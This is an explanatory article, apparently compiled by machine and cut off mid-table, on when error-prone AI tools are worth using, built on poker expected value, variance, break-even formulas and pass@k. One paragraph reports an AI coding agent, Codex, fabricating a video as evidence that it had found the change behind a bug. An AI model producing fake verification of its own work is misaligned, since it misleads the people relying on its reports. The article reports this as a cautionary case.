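# Getting reliable value from unreliable AI tools: expected value, repeated attempts and error correction

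## Expected value, variance and the comparison with poker

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write code and look things up, but some of their output is wrong. Such a tool can still be worth using if the gains from its good results exceed the losses from its bad ones. People who defend the use of unreliable AI tools often compare it with poker, where a good player loses many hands but comes out ahead over thousands of them. The comparison relies on expected value, variance, independence and the law of large numbers, four ideas from probability theory that are easier to see in poker than in office work.

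### A call that usually loses

Suppose a pot holds $200 and a player must put in $100 to stay in the hand, with no more betting to come. Winning brings a gain of $200 and losing costs $100, a price that players describe as pot odds of two to one. The expected value of a choice is its average result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If the player wins with probability *p*, the call has an expected value of

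200*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 100 dollars,

which comes to zero when *p* is one third. The mathematician Noga Alon, in *Poker, Chance and Skill*, gives the same rule in another form: bet when the pot after the bet, multiplied by the probability of winning, exceeds the wager. A player with a 40% chance should therefore call. The call loses three times in five, yet it earns $20 on average, and folding earns nothing.

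Small errors in estimating a probability matter more than they seem to. In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, the forecaster and poker player Nate Silver describes calling at two to one and learning afterwards from a computer solver that the hand had a 31% chance of winning, when it needed 33% to break even. Silver counts that as a big blunder. A $100 call at those odds loses $7 on average, which is hard to notice when each hand ends either $200 up or $100 down.

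Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between the results and their expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars. For the call with a 40% chance, the two possible results lie $180 above and $120 below the expected value of $20, so the variance is 0.4 × 180² + 0.6 × 120² = 21,600. The standard deviation is about $147, or about seven times the expected value. A gift of $20 has the same expected value but no variance.

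### From one hand to a hundred thousand

Two results are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, which is roughly what a fair shuffle achieves between hands. Expected values always add up over a series of hands, and variances do too if the hands are independent. After *n* similar independent hands, the expected total is therefore *n* times as large as for one hand, while the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is only √*n* times as large. As the number of hands grows, the average result per hand therefore approaches the expected value, which is the law of large numbers.

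Poker players count winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands. According to OddsReference, a betting statistics site, 5 big blinds per 100 hands is a strong win rate in no-limit Texas hold'em, and the standard deviation is typically 60 to 100 big blinds per 100 hands. PokerGods' *Poker Variance Calculator* gives a range of 80 to 120. The table assumes a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard deviation of 90, which is within both ranges.

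| Hands played | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the average per 100 hands | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 285 | 28 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 9 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,846 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | under 1 in 10 million |

Ten thousand hands are 100 blocks of 100, so the standard deviation of the total is 90 × √100 = 900, against expected winnings of 500. The player loses money overall if the result is more than 0.56 standard deviations below the expected winnings, which happens 29% of the time. Over 100,000 hands, the chance of an overall loss falls to 4%, even though the standard deviation of the total rises to 2,846. The chance falls because expected winnings grow faster than the standard deviation, not because later hands repay earlier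 losses.

These percentages assume that the total follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Card Player's *Variance* objects that poker results are not normally distributed, and that a player's win rate rises and falls with the number of weak opponents at the table. The first objection matters less as the number of hands grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent results is approximately normally distributed even when single results are not, and the version that Alon uses lets every hand have its own expected value and variance. The second objection still holds, because a player who types one fixed win rate into a calculator has guessed at the most important number.

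The number of hands a skilled player needs to be reliably ahead depends on the size of the player's edge relative to the variation in results. Alon analyses a toy game in which two players each get a random number between 0 and 1 and either fold or bet one chip. Against an opponent who bets at random, a skilled player bets when the number is at least one half, and gains an average of an eighth of a chip per hand, with a variance of 15/64. After 60 hands, the skilled player has a 2.3% chance of not being ahead. The player in the table needs about 130,000 hands to reach the same 2.3% chance, because the edge in real poker is much smaller relative to the variation.

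*Variance*, an essay on the website of the poker professional Phil Galfond, shows that reducing variance can make a player more likely to lose if it also lowers the win rate. A player with a win rate of 5 and a standard deviation of 70 has a 13% chance of losing over a year of 25,000 hands. If a more timid style lowers the standard deviation to 50 but also lowers the win rate to 2, the chance of a losing year rises to 26%. Doubling the original win rate to 10, with the standard deviation still at 70, reduces that chance to 1.2%.

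Records of actual play support the theory. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed 456 million results of individual players in individual hands from an online poker site. They identified the best and worst one percent of regular players over six months, then randomly sampled hands that each group played in the following six months. The best group finished behind the worst 47% of the time over 10 hands, 43% over 100, 29% over 1,000 and 4% over 10,000. The pattern appears in fewer hands than in the table because the two groups differed widely, by about 21 big blinds per 100 hands.

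### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Chance in poker comes from the shuffle, while in a language model most of it comes from a deliberate random draw. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that a model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next set of probabilities, so one different word early on can lead to a different answer.

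A setting named temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) states the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 87%. At 2, it falls to 51%, and the weakest candidate's rises to 19%. Higher temperatures produce a wider range of answers, including more that are completely wrong. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

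Setting the temperature to zero should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the difference to the number of requests the server was handling at once, which affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the last digits of the sum. When he replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical.

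So a model's answers can vary even when the user has tried to prevent it, but they can also stay the same when the user wants them to differ. Foster gave a simple two-option game to Gemma 4 31B, an openly available Google model, at a temperature of 1, and asked for 40 replies to each version of the prompt in separate conversations. In 65 of the 72 versions that attached a larger prize to one of the options, the model chose the same option all 40 times. The reasoning before each answer could differ between runs and still lead to the same choice. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) concludes that asking a model the same question several times helps only if something makes the answers differ.

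### Judging the policy rather than the answer

The argument for AI tools relies on viewing these draws the way a poker player views hands. Each answer depends partly on chance, so a wrong one is weak evidence that asking was a mistake. The user is really choosing a policy: which tasks to hand over, how to word them, how to check the results and when to do the job by hand. If that policy has a positive expected value, a bad answer, like a lost hand, is no reason to abandon it.

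Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging the quality of a decision by its outcome, as Annie Duke, a former professional player who trained in psychology, explains in Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017). If somebody offers two dollars against one on the flip of a fair coin, Duke says, accepting is right, and ten losses in a row would not make it wrong. (Ten losses in a row happen about once in a thousand tries.) Duke does think outcomes become informative as they accumulate. One car accident reveals little about a driver, but fifteen in a year reveal a good deal. Resulting is a mistake about small samples, so avoiding it does not justify dismissing a chatbot's fiftieth bad answer as variance.

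Ross Palmer, in *We need to stop "resulting"*, applies Duke's idea to company AI projects and calls resulting a bigger problem there than hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Palmer has watched leaders conclude that the company should never have touched AI because a chatbot disappointed one customer, or want to replace the whole staff because a demonstration went well. Palmer recommends that a company write down its bet beforehand, stating what it expects to happen, how confident it is as a percentage, and what would change its mind.

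Of the two errors, misplaced enthusiasm may be the more harmful. In Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto sorts decisions by whether the decision was good and whether the outcome was good. He worries most about bad decisions with good outcomes, because they teach people to repeat them. An employee who pastes an unread AI summary into a contract without any bad consequences has made such a decision. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* extends the distinction to AI systems that make decisions, for instance in insurance underwriting, where accuracy on a test set with known answers does not show whether a system chooses well under uncertainty.

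In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, published in Silver Bulletin in 2025, Silver wrote that language models were somewhere between marginally helpful and incredibly impressive "perhaps 80 percent of the time". That figure is one heavy user's impression of that year's models, not a measurement. His explanation of why the models were useful despite the other 20 percent is more valuable than the figure. He nearly always used them for tasks he could have done himself, so he could tell when their answers were wrong. For example, finding the city for each arena in a basketball database took about 20 minutes with a model and Silver checking its work, instead of several hours.

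*Why AI Isn't Like Poker*, a newsletter article from Hedgineer, which builds AI tools for investment firms, rejects the comparison. It argues that models are now so capable that a bad result reflects how people built and prompted the tool, not bad luck. Hedgineer has a commercial interest in this claim, and the newsletter concedes that one prompt can give wildly different results on two tries. The argument is still partly right, because users can fix some causes of failure, whereas a poker player can't change the deck. If a tool fails whenever a prompt leaves out the date, the user can add it, but anyone who attributes every failure to variance will never look for such a fault. Prompts and tool design are part of the policy, and a good policy includes improving them.

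Using a tool on many tasks is different from making many attempts at one task, though both are called "playing the long game". Suppose a tool is right on 80% of tasks, independently. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number of right answers is 800 with a standard deviation of about 13, so the count will almost always land between 760 and 840. A manager can plan around that range, but about 200 answers are still wrong, and a predictable total doesn't help a customer who receives one of them.

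Repeated attempts at one task can lower the error rate itself. If three attempts each have an independent 80% chance of being right, all three fail in only 0.8% of cases. The answers may disagree, so the user needs a way to tell the good from the bad, such as a test suite for code or a person who knows the subject. The comparison with poker applies only to using a tool on many tasks, because a player can't replay a hand three times and keep the best result.

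### What poker supplies and AI use may lack

Playing more hands helps only a player with a positive edge. Someone who loses 5 big blinds per 100 hands has a 29% chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands and a 4% chance after 100,000. A positive edge is less common than poker's reputation suggests. Only 32% of the players studied by Potter van Loon and colleagues finished ahead after the site took its commission, though many had played too few hands for their results to mean much. With an AI tool, the subscription and the hours spent checking reduce the gains as the commission does in poker. The size of the edge is also harder to know than in poker. Duke assumes a fair coin but adds that in most real decisions nobody has examined the coin.

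Poker also reshuffles the deck between hands, whereas a second attempt by the same model at the same problem may be far from independent of the first. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, with ten attempts at each problem in its plain version, and about 60% of the answers were right. If attempts were independent with that success rate, a model would fail all ten attempts at a problem about once in 10,000 cases, but this happened in 20% of cases. Part of the gap arises because some problems are harder than others, and part because Akimitsu set the temperature to zero, which suppresses variation. Neither cause makes repeated attempts more useful to someone asking one model the same hard question. Errors can also be linked across different tasks that use the same faulty prompt. The spread of the average result then shrinks more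 slowly as tasks are added than it would with independent errors.

The result of a poker hand is clear as soon as it ends, but few AI tasks show so quickly whether an attempt succeeded. *the insight gacha*, an essay named after games that give out random prizes, compares a language model to a slot machine with unlabeled prizes. A hundred pulls might produce ninety obvious ideas, nine interesting ones and one brilliant one. Wrong answers can also look complete. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to the problems and asked for explanations, accuracy fell to 49%, yet 92% of the responses still contained an explanation, and in 85% the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. Silver had a similar experience when he asked OpenAI's o3 model to simulate a poker hand. It described the play in confident jargon but gave the pot to the wrong players, an error Silver caught because he knows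 poker.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. Silver could have looked up every arena himself, but using the model still saved him hours. The slot-machine essay therefore goes too far when it claims that a user who knows enough to verify an answer probably didn't need the model. Its criticism is reasonable where checking takes as long as doing the work, or requires knowledge the user lacks.

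AI tools also differ from poker in how much a single bet can lose. A player in a cash game can lose no more in one hand than the chips they have on the table, and the theorem Alon relies on requires every result to stay within a fixed bound. An AI system with access to a company's payments or its only copy of a database has no such limit unless someone sets one. A single error can lose more than years of small gains have brought in, and even a player with an edge can't keep playing once the bankroll is gone.

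A final difference is that poker hands come quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as it seems. Potter van Loon and colleagues estimate that a player at one online table gets through 60 to 80 hands an hour. The live player in *Variance*, at 30 hands an hour and 16 hours a week, needs four years to reach 100,000 hands. A programmer who sends a model fifty requests every working day passes 10,000 requests within a year, which is something like a long run. The company roll-outs that worry Palmer happen perhaps once in several years. Expected value is still the right way to choose between the options, but there won't be enough later roll-outs to bring the average result close to it, and a leader who chose well may have only a failure to show. The percentage written down beforehand is then almost the only evidence that the bet was sound.

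## When a tool that is often wrong is worth using

In poker, the price of a call determines how often a player must win to break even. The price of using an AI tool is mostly the user's time, and it leads to a break-even success rate in the same way. Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task by hand. One attempt with the tool costs *a* minutes, which covers writing the prompt, waiting, checking the result and the fee, converted into working time. With probability *p* the attempt succeeds and the person can stop. Otherwise the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time is

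*a* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is less than *H* when

*p* > *a*/*H*.

If a task takes 45 minutes by hand and trying the tool first takes 11, the break-even success rate is about 24%, so a tool that fails three times in four still saves about 15 seconds per task on average. At a 50% success rate, it saves an average of 11.5 minutes per task, even though half of the tasks take 56 minutes instead of 45.

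Under the same rule, even a tool that is usually right may not be worth using. Ethan Mollick's *Management as AI superpower* (2026) describes a one-hour task whose result takes half an hour to check, and advises handing it over only if success is very likely. A chance of success a little above one half is enough to save time on average. But even a tool that never failed would save less than 30 minutes, so the advice is sensible for anyone who wants more than a trivial gain.

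### The Futzing Fraction

Few people give up after one attempt. If every attempt has the same success rate, independently of the others, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so trying until the tool succeeds costs *a*/*p* minutes. That is less than *H* under the same condition as before, *p* > *a*/*H*. The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, a sceptic about generative AI, turned this comparison into a ratio in *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), "futzing" being aimless fiddling:

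FF = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*).

Here *W* is the time to write a prompt, *I* the time the model takes to run, *C* the time to check the output and *E* the fee converted to working time. *P* is the success rate. A result above 1 means the tool takes more time than it saves.

In Lefkowitz's example, the task takes 45 minutes by hand. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, running the model one and checking the output five, and the fee is worth about a second of the user's time, so each attempt takes roughly 11 minutes. If the user needs two attempts on average, the fraction is 0.49 (22 minutes out of 45). It rises to 0.73 with three attempts, 0.98 with four and 1.22 with five, when the user spends 55 minutes on the 45-minute task.

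Lefkowitz considers these numbers comically generous to the tool, and the five minutes for checking may be the most generous of them. If checking takes 20 minutes, an attempt takes 26 and the break-even success rate rises from 24% to 58%. People often judge a colleague's claim quickly by whether the colleague uses the field's vocabulary correctly. That shortcut fails with a model trained on the literature of every field, because its wrong answers use the right vocabulary too, so the checker has to consult the primary sources.

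The essay is less convincing when it argues that users almost always have to prompt more than once, so *P* starts at 50% and goes down from there. The average number of attempts can be anywhere between one and two. A tool that succeeds on the first attempt at most tasks can easily have a *P* of 80%.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, do the same calculation in dollars. For each problem, they divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate, then take either that figure or the cost of hiring an expert, whichever is lower. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average was $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost more per word but was right more often. These figures leave out the time a person would spend checking answers, because the correct answers were already known.

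All these formulas assume that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next, that the check makes no mistakes, and that a wrong answer does no harm beyond the wasted time.

### When a failure is a reason to stop

A failed attempt usually reveals something about the task. Suppose a tool has a success rate of 80% on half of a user's tasks and 5% on the other half, and the user can't tell in advance which tasks are which. The expected success rate of a first attempt is 42.5%, comfortably above the break-even rate of 24%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the 500 easy ones produce 100 failures and the 500 hard ones produce 475. After one failure, the chance that the task is an easy one is therefore 100/575, or 17%, and the expected success rate of a second attempt is

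0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.18.

That is below break-even, so the user should stop after one failure. A second failure would lower the estimate to 8%, so continuing wouldn't help either. The table compares several policies for these tasks, assuming the work takes 45 minutes by hand and each attempt takes 11.

| Policy | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 45 |
| Try once, then do it by hand | 37 |
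| Try up to twice, then do it by hand | 39 |
| Keep trying until the tool succeeds | 117 |
| Use the tool only on easy tasks, until it succeeds | 29 |

Refusing to give up takes so long because a hard task needs 20 attempts on average, which take 220 minutes. A user who measured the success rate of first attempts as 42.5% and put that into the Futzing Fraction would get 0.58 and expect to spend 26 minutes per task. Lefkowitz instead defines *P* as one divided by the average number of attempts, which gives the correct answer of 2.6, but a user can calculate that average only after making all those attempts.

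Stopping after one failure is right here only if a second attempt takes as long as the first and is no more likely to succeed. If the user can reuse most of the prompt and the second attempt takes 7 minutes, break-even falls to 16%, so an 18% chance of success is just worth taking. A failure may also show what the prompt left out, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Lefkowitz averages out this effect by treating a model that rarely succeeds on the first prompt but usually does by the fourth as having a *P* of 25%. In practice, having a specific correction to make is a much better reason to try again than hoping for better luck.

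The last row of the table shows that, in this example, knowing which tasks suit the tool saves nearly 8 minutes per task compared with trying everything once. Some of that knowledge comes with experience in the subject. Anthropic found that sessions with its programming tool Claude Code succeed more often when the user knows more about the field, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. A success rate measured for one group of users on one set of tasks is therefore only a rough guide for anyone else.

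### Errors that slip through

So far, a failure has cost only the time of the attempt. In reality, people who check AI output accept some wrong answers, which are false positives. Let *q* be the probability that a task ends with a wrong answer slipping through, and *L* the net cost of that error. The cost is net because the user who accepts a wrong answer at least avoids doing the task by hand. The value of one attempt per task then becomes

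*pH* − *a* − *qL*.

With a success rate of 50%, the tool in the 45-minute example saves an average of 11.5 minutes per task before counting missed errors. If the user misses 5% of the wrong answers, then *q* is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or one task in 40. If each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix, the expected loss from errors is 15 minutes per task, which turns the gain into a net loss of 3.5 minutes. The tool would now need a success rate of 55%, instead of 24%, to break even. Spending five more minutes on checking would reduce the net loss to one minute per task if it halved the share of wrong answers that the user misses.

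A person working by hand makes mistakes as well, so a fair comparison subtracts the errors that the person would have made anyway.

An error can easily waste more time than the original task took. Lefkowitz imagines a junior programmer who asks a model how a system works, believes a wrong answer and builds on it for some time. When the junior asks a senior colleague for help, the colleague has to correct the misunderstanding as well as the code, so both of them lose time.

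In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes a near miss with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Luu asked it to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video in which the feature worked before that change and failed after it. Something about the video bothered Luu, who tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the evidence was fake. Codex had made the video in an artificial browser environment instead of the real one. Luu went on to use agents more heavily but relies on extensive automated testing, which is consistent if the testing keeps *q* low enough.

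Errors of this kind are also hard to learn from. If one task in 40 ends in an undetected error, a user has a 60% chance of getting through the first 20 tasks without one. That user will probably conclude that the tool saves 11.5 minutes per task, even though it loses 3.5 minutes per task in the long run.

How often a tool fails and how much a failure costs are separate questions, and Marc Brooker's *It’s time to be right* (2026) uses them to sort the people who can benefit from an AI agent. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing division, considers four cases:

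- If defects are frequent and serious, almost nobody will use the agent.
- If they are frequent but trivial, it suits work where sloppiness is acceptable, such as one-off scripts or a summary of an email about a children's soccer league.
- If they are rare but serious, only experts can use it, because somebody has to review and debug the output, which may take more understanding than producing it did.
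- If they are rare and trivial, everyone can use it.

The formula gives the same ordering and shows that accuracy alone can be badly misleading. Suppose again that the task takes 45 minutes and 5% of wrong answers slip through. A tool that is right half the time saves nearly 11 minutes per task if each missed error wastes 30 minutes. A tool that is right 95% of the time loses 43 minutes per task if each missed error wastes 500 hours. Brooker therefore wants benchmarks to score the severity of failures as well as their number, and argues that defects will limit the market for AI agents more than any lack of capability. Amazon sells tools for preventing such defects, so Brooker has an interest in that conclusion, but that interest doesn't affect the arithmetic. The arithmetic does assume that the user can absorb an occasional 500-hour loss, and users can't absorb every loss.

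### Estimates for professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates *p*, *H* and the time needed to check a result for a broad range of office work. The tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the time estimates, the human experts needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. Dividing the review time by the experts' time gives a break-even success rate of 27%, or slightly more once the model's running time is included.

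The table shows how much faster than an unaided expert each approach would be. A figure below 1 means that it would be slower.

| Model | Share of tasks where it beat the expert | Model's running time alone | One attempt, then by hand | Attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
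| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the best models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. The models' running times explain this figure, which, as Axios warned, leaves out human work. When reviewing and redoing are included, GPT-5's speedup falls from a factor of 90 to 1.12, a saving of about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. Retrying increases that saving because GPT-5 is above break-even. GPT-4o is well below break-even, so using it slows the expert down, and retrying adds to the delay.

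These figures come from calculations rather than from observing people at work, and they err in both directions. Patwardhan and colleagues think they understate how much the models help, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But as with the easy and hard tasks above, the last column exaggerates the benefit of retrying because it applies one average success rate to every task. The models did much better in some occupations than in others, and better on short tasks than on long ones.

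The definition of success matters even more. The table counts as successes only the results that graders preferred to the expert's. When other graders looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they rated about 29% as bad or worse. They rated most of the others as either better than the expert's or acceptable but weaker. If acceptable results also count, GPT-5's success rate rises from 39% to something like 82%, and trying it once makes the expert about twice as fast. The graders also rated roughly 3% of the losing results as catastrophic because, for example, they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the harm from such mistakes, which amounts to setting *qL* to zero.

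Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference version of the paper has the same time and cost figures, but the models have improved since. Mollick recalculated the saving with GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts on 72% of tasks, and got three hours on a seven-hour task. He assumed one hour for checking, which would give a saving of about four hours, but his result fits the 109 minutes in the paper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives a rate of 84.9% for the newer model. With the old review time, that would save 3.8 hours per task and make the expert 2.3 times as fast. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026.

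Part of the apparent rise from 39% to 85% comes from counting ties as successes in the newer figures but not in the 39%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the two measures separately for this reason. A high score on these tasks also does not carry over to harder ones. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on difficult work in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%. If that is roughly its success rate, using it for such work saves time only when an attempt, including checking, takes less than about an eighth of the time the work takes by hand.

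At a success rate of 85%, an expert would spend more time reviewing the model's work on the average GDPval task (109 minutes) than redoing its failures (about 61 minutes). Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if the expert still reviewed everything, so faster checking would now save more time than better answers.

Fees hardly matter in this setting. The paper's figures imply that an attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, against $86 for the expert's review. Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Sol equal to GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Yet Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a leading but expensive model. The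 fee is negligible when a professional reads every result, but it may be most of *a* when software does the checking or the task is worth only a few cents.

### Poker or a slot machine

Critics of AI tools tend to compare them to slot machines. Slot machines and poker both involve many losses and an occasional big win, but a good poker player has a positive expected value, while casinos set up slot machines so that the customer's is negative. An AI tool's expected value can be positive or negative, depending on whether *p* exceeds *a*/*H* by enough to make up for undetected errors, and this may change for the same person within a day.

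Lefkowitz focuses on why users fail to notice whether a tool is worth using. They easily forget losing ten minutes to a useless answer, because computers often waste ten minutes. When a prompt completes a four-hour task, it feels like magic, and the user may not notice that it took six hours of ten-minute prompts. A gambler in a casino can at least see the cash running out. Users who rely on memory will therefore underestimate the time they spend checking and overestimate the success rate, which is one reason researchers run timed trials of programmers instead of asking for their impressions. Lefkowitz recommends deciding beforehand how to measure checking time and success rate, and how many minutes to spend before giving up.

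*AI Coding is Gambling* describes a developer's own experience of this problem. AI has made the developer more confident with unfamiliar software and has led to more hours of coding, but the developer can't say whether the work has become more efficient or has turned into pulling a slot machine's lever until the jackpot comes. The essay's main complaint is that the tool takes over the satisfying part of the job and leaves the developer with the cleanup, which the break-even rule doesn't take into account.

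Anthropic makes the same comparison in *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025), which suggests treating the tool like a slot machine by saving the current state of the work, letting Claude run for 30 minutes, and then either accepting the result or starting again. It recommends starting again because this often works better than correcting Claude's mistakes. This is a sensible way to limit the time and work lost in each attempt, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a user still needs a rule for when to stop.

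If errors do no lasting harm, a user can tell quite soon from a simple record whether a tool saves time. The record should include the minutes spent on each attempt, whether the user accepted the result, and the user's advance estimate of how long the task would take by hand. With the 45-minute task and a success rate of 50%, the chance of being behind after 20 tasks is under 1%, whereas the typical winning poker player needed more than 100,000 hands to be nearly as safe. Rare errors take far longer to detect. If one task in 40 ends in a missed error that loses the user 600 minutes, the user would need about 3,000 tasks before the average loss of 3.5 minutes per task could be clearly distinguished from chance, and would have to trace each error back to the tool. A user with a few dozen tasks on record does better to estimate *q* and *L* separately, for instance by rechecking a sample of accepted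 answers much more carefully.

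## Trying many times with a reliable check

When a person checks every answer, retrying soon becomes expensive. For some tasks, software can do the checking instead. A test suite runs a program on inputs with known outputs, and a proof checker checks each step of a mathematical proof. The user can then leave a computer to generate and check attempts until one passes or the budget runs out. If an attempt and its check together cost 50 cents, and the task would take $50 worth of a person's time, the break-even success rate is 1%.

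Assume for now that the check is always right, although real test suites accept some wrong programs. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 90% after 22 attempts and 99% after 44. The loop stops at the first success, so with a limit of 22 it makes 9 attempts on average. At a success rate of 1%, reaching a 90% chance takes about 230 attempts.

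With a perfect check, the loop never returns a wrong answer. This eliminates the undetected errors that made some tools not worth using. When the loop fails, it returns nothing, so the user knows to do the task another way.

### Why the average success rate misleads

The formula applies to one task at a time. For a set of tasks, researchers measure coverage, or pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates coverage whenever some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the success rate is 20% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 10%, but coverage can never exceed 50%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that, in general, coverage can rise only to the share of tasks with a success rate above zero.

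The table compares three sets of tasks, each with an average success rate of 10%. In the last column, the success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 2.25, so many are close to zero but none are exactly zero.

| Attempts per task | Coverage if every task is at 10% | Coverage if half are at 20%, half at zero | Coverage if many are close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
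| 10 | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 88% |

Real coverage is much closer to the last two columns than to the first. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran 13 fairly small open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single attempt was right 34.3% of the time on average, and 30 attempts raised coverage to 54.4%. If every problem had been equally hard, 30 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

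Repeated failures are again a reason to stop. In the half-and-half example, ten failures in a row reduce the chance that the tool can solve the task from 50% to about 10%.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of attempts

Researchers usually make a fixed number of attempts *N* at each task, count the number correct, *c*, and use these counts to estimate coverage for every *k* up to *N*. Putting the measured success rate *c*/*N* into the formula gives 1 − (1 − *c*/*N*)ᵏ, which is too low on average.

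Suppose the true success rate on a task is 10%, and both *N* and *k* are ten. The chance of at least one success is 65%. If exactly one of the ten attempts succeeds, which happens 39% of the time, the naive estimate is only 65%, even though this set of ten contains a success. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the naive estimate is 49%. It is this low because (1 − *x*)ᵏ is a convex function of the measured success rate *x*, so a slight underestimate of that rate raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

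The standard remedy is a formula that Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

pass@k = 1 − (*N* − *c* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*),

where "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *N*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 20 attempts are correct, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 45%. The naive formula gives 41%. Averaging the unbiased estimates over all tasks gives the coverage of the set.

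The formula gives no estimate for more than *N* attempts. A task with no successes counts as zero, even if its true success rate is one in a million.

### Large Language Monkeys

In 2024, most users still let a model make only one attempt at each problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 10,000. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 attempted math word problems from GSM8K, harder ones from MATH, competition mathematics from MiniF2F written in the proof language Lean, and programming contest problems from CodeContests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues from GitHub.

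Lean and test suites automatically check answers for the last three sets. For GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues compared the final answers with an answer key. A user without the key would have to choose among thousands of conflicting answers, so coverage on those two sets is only an upper limit on what they could achieve.

On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, the tiny model Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be lucky guessing, since only the final answer was checked. On CodeContests, no Pythia model of any size solved any problems in 10,000 attempts.

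Several attempts with a cheap model could also beat one attempt with an expensive model. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
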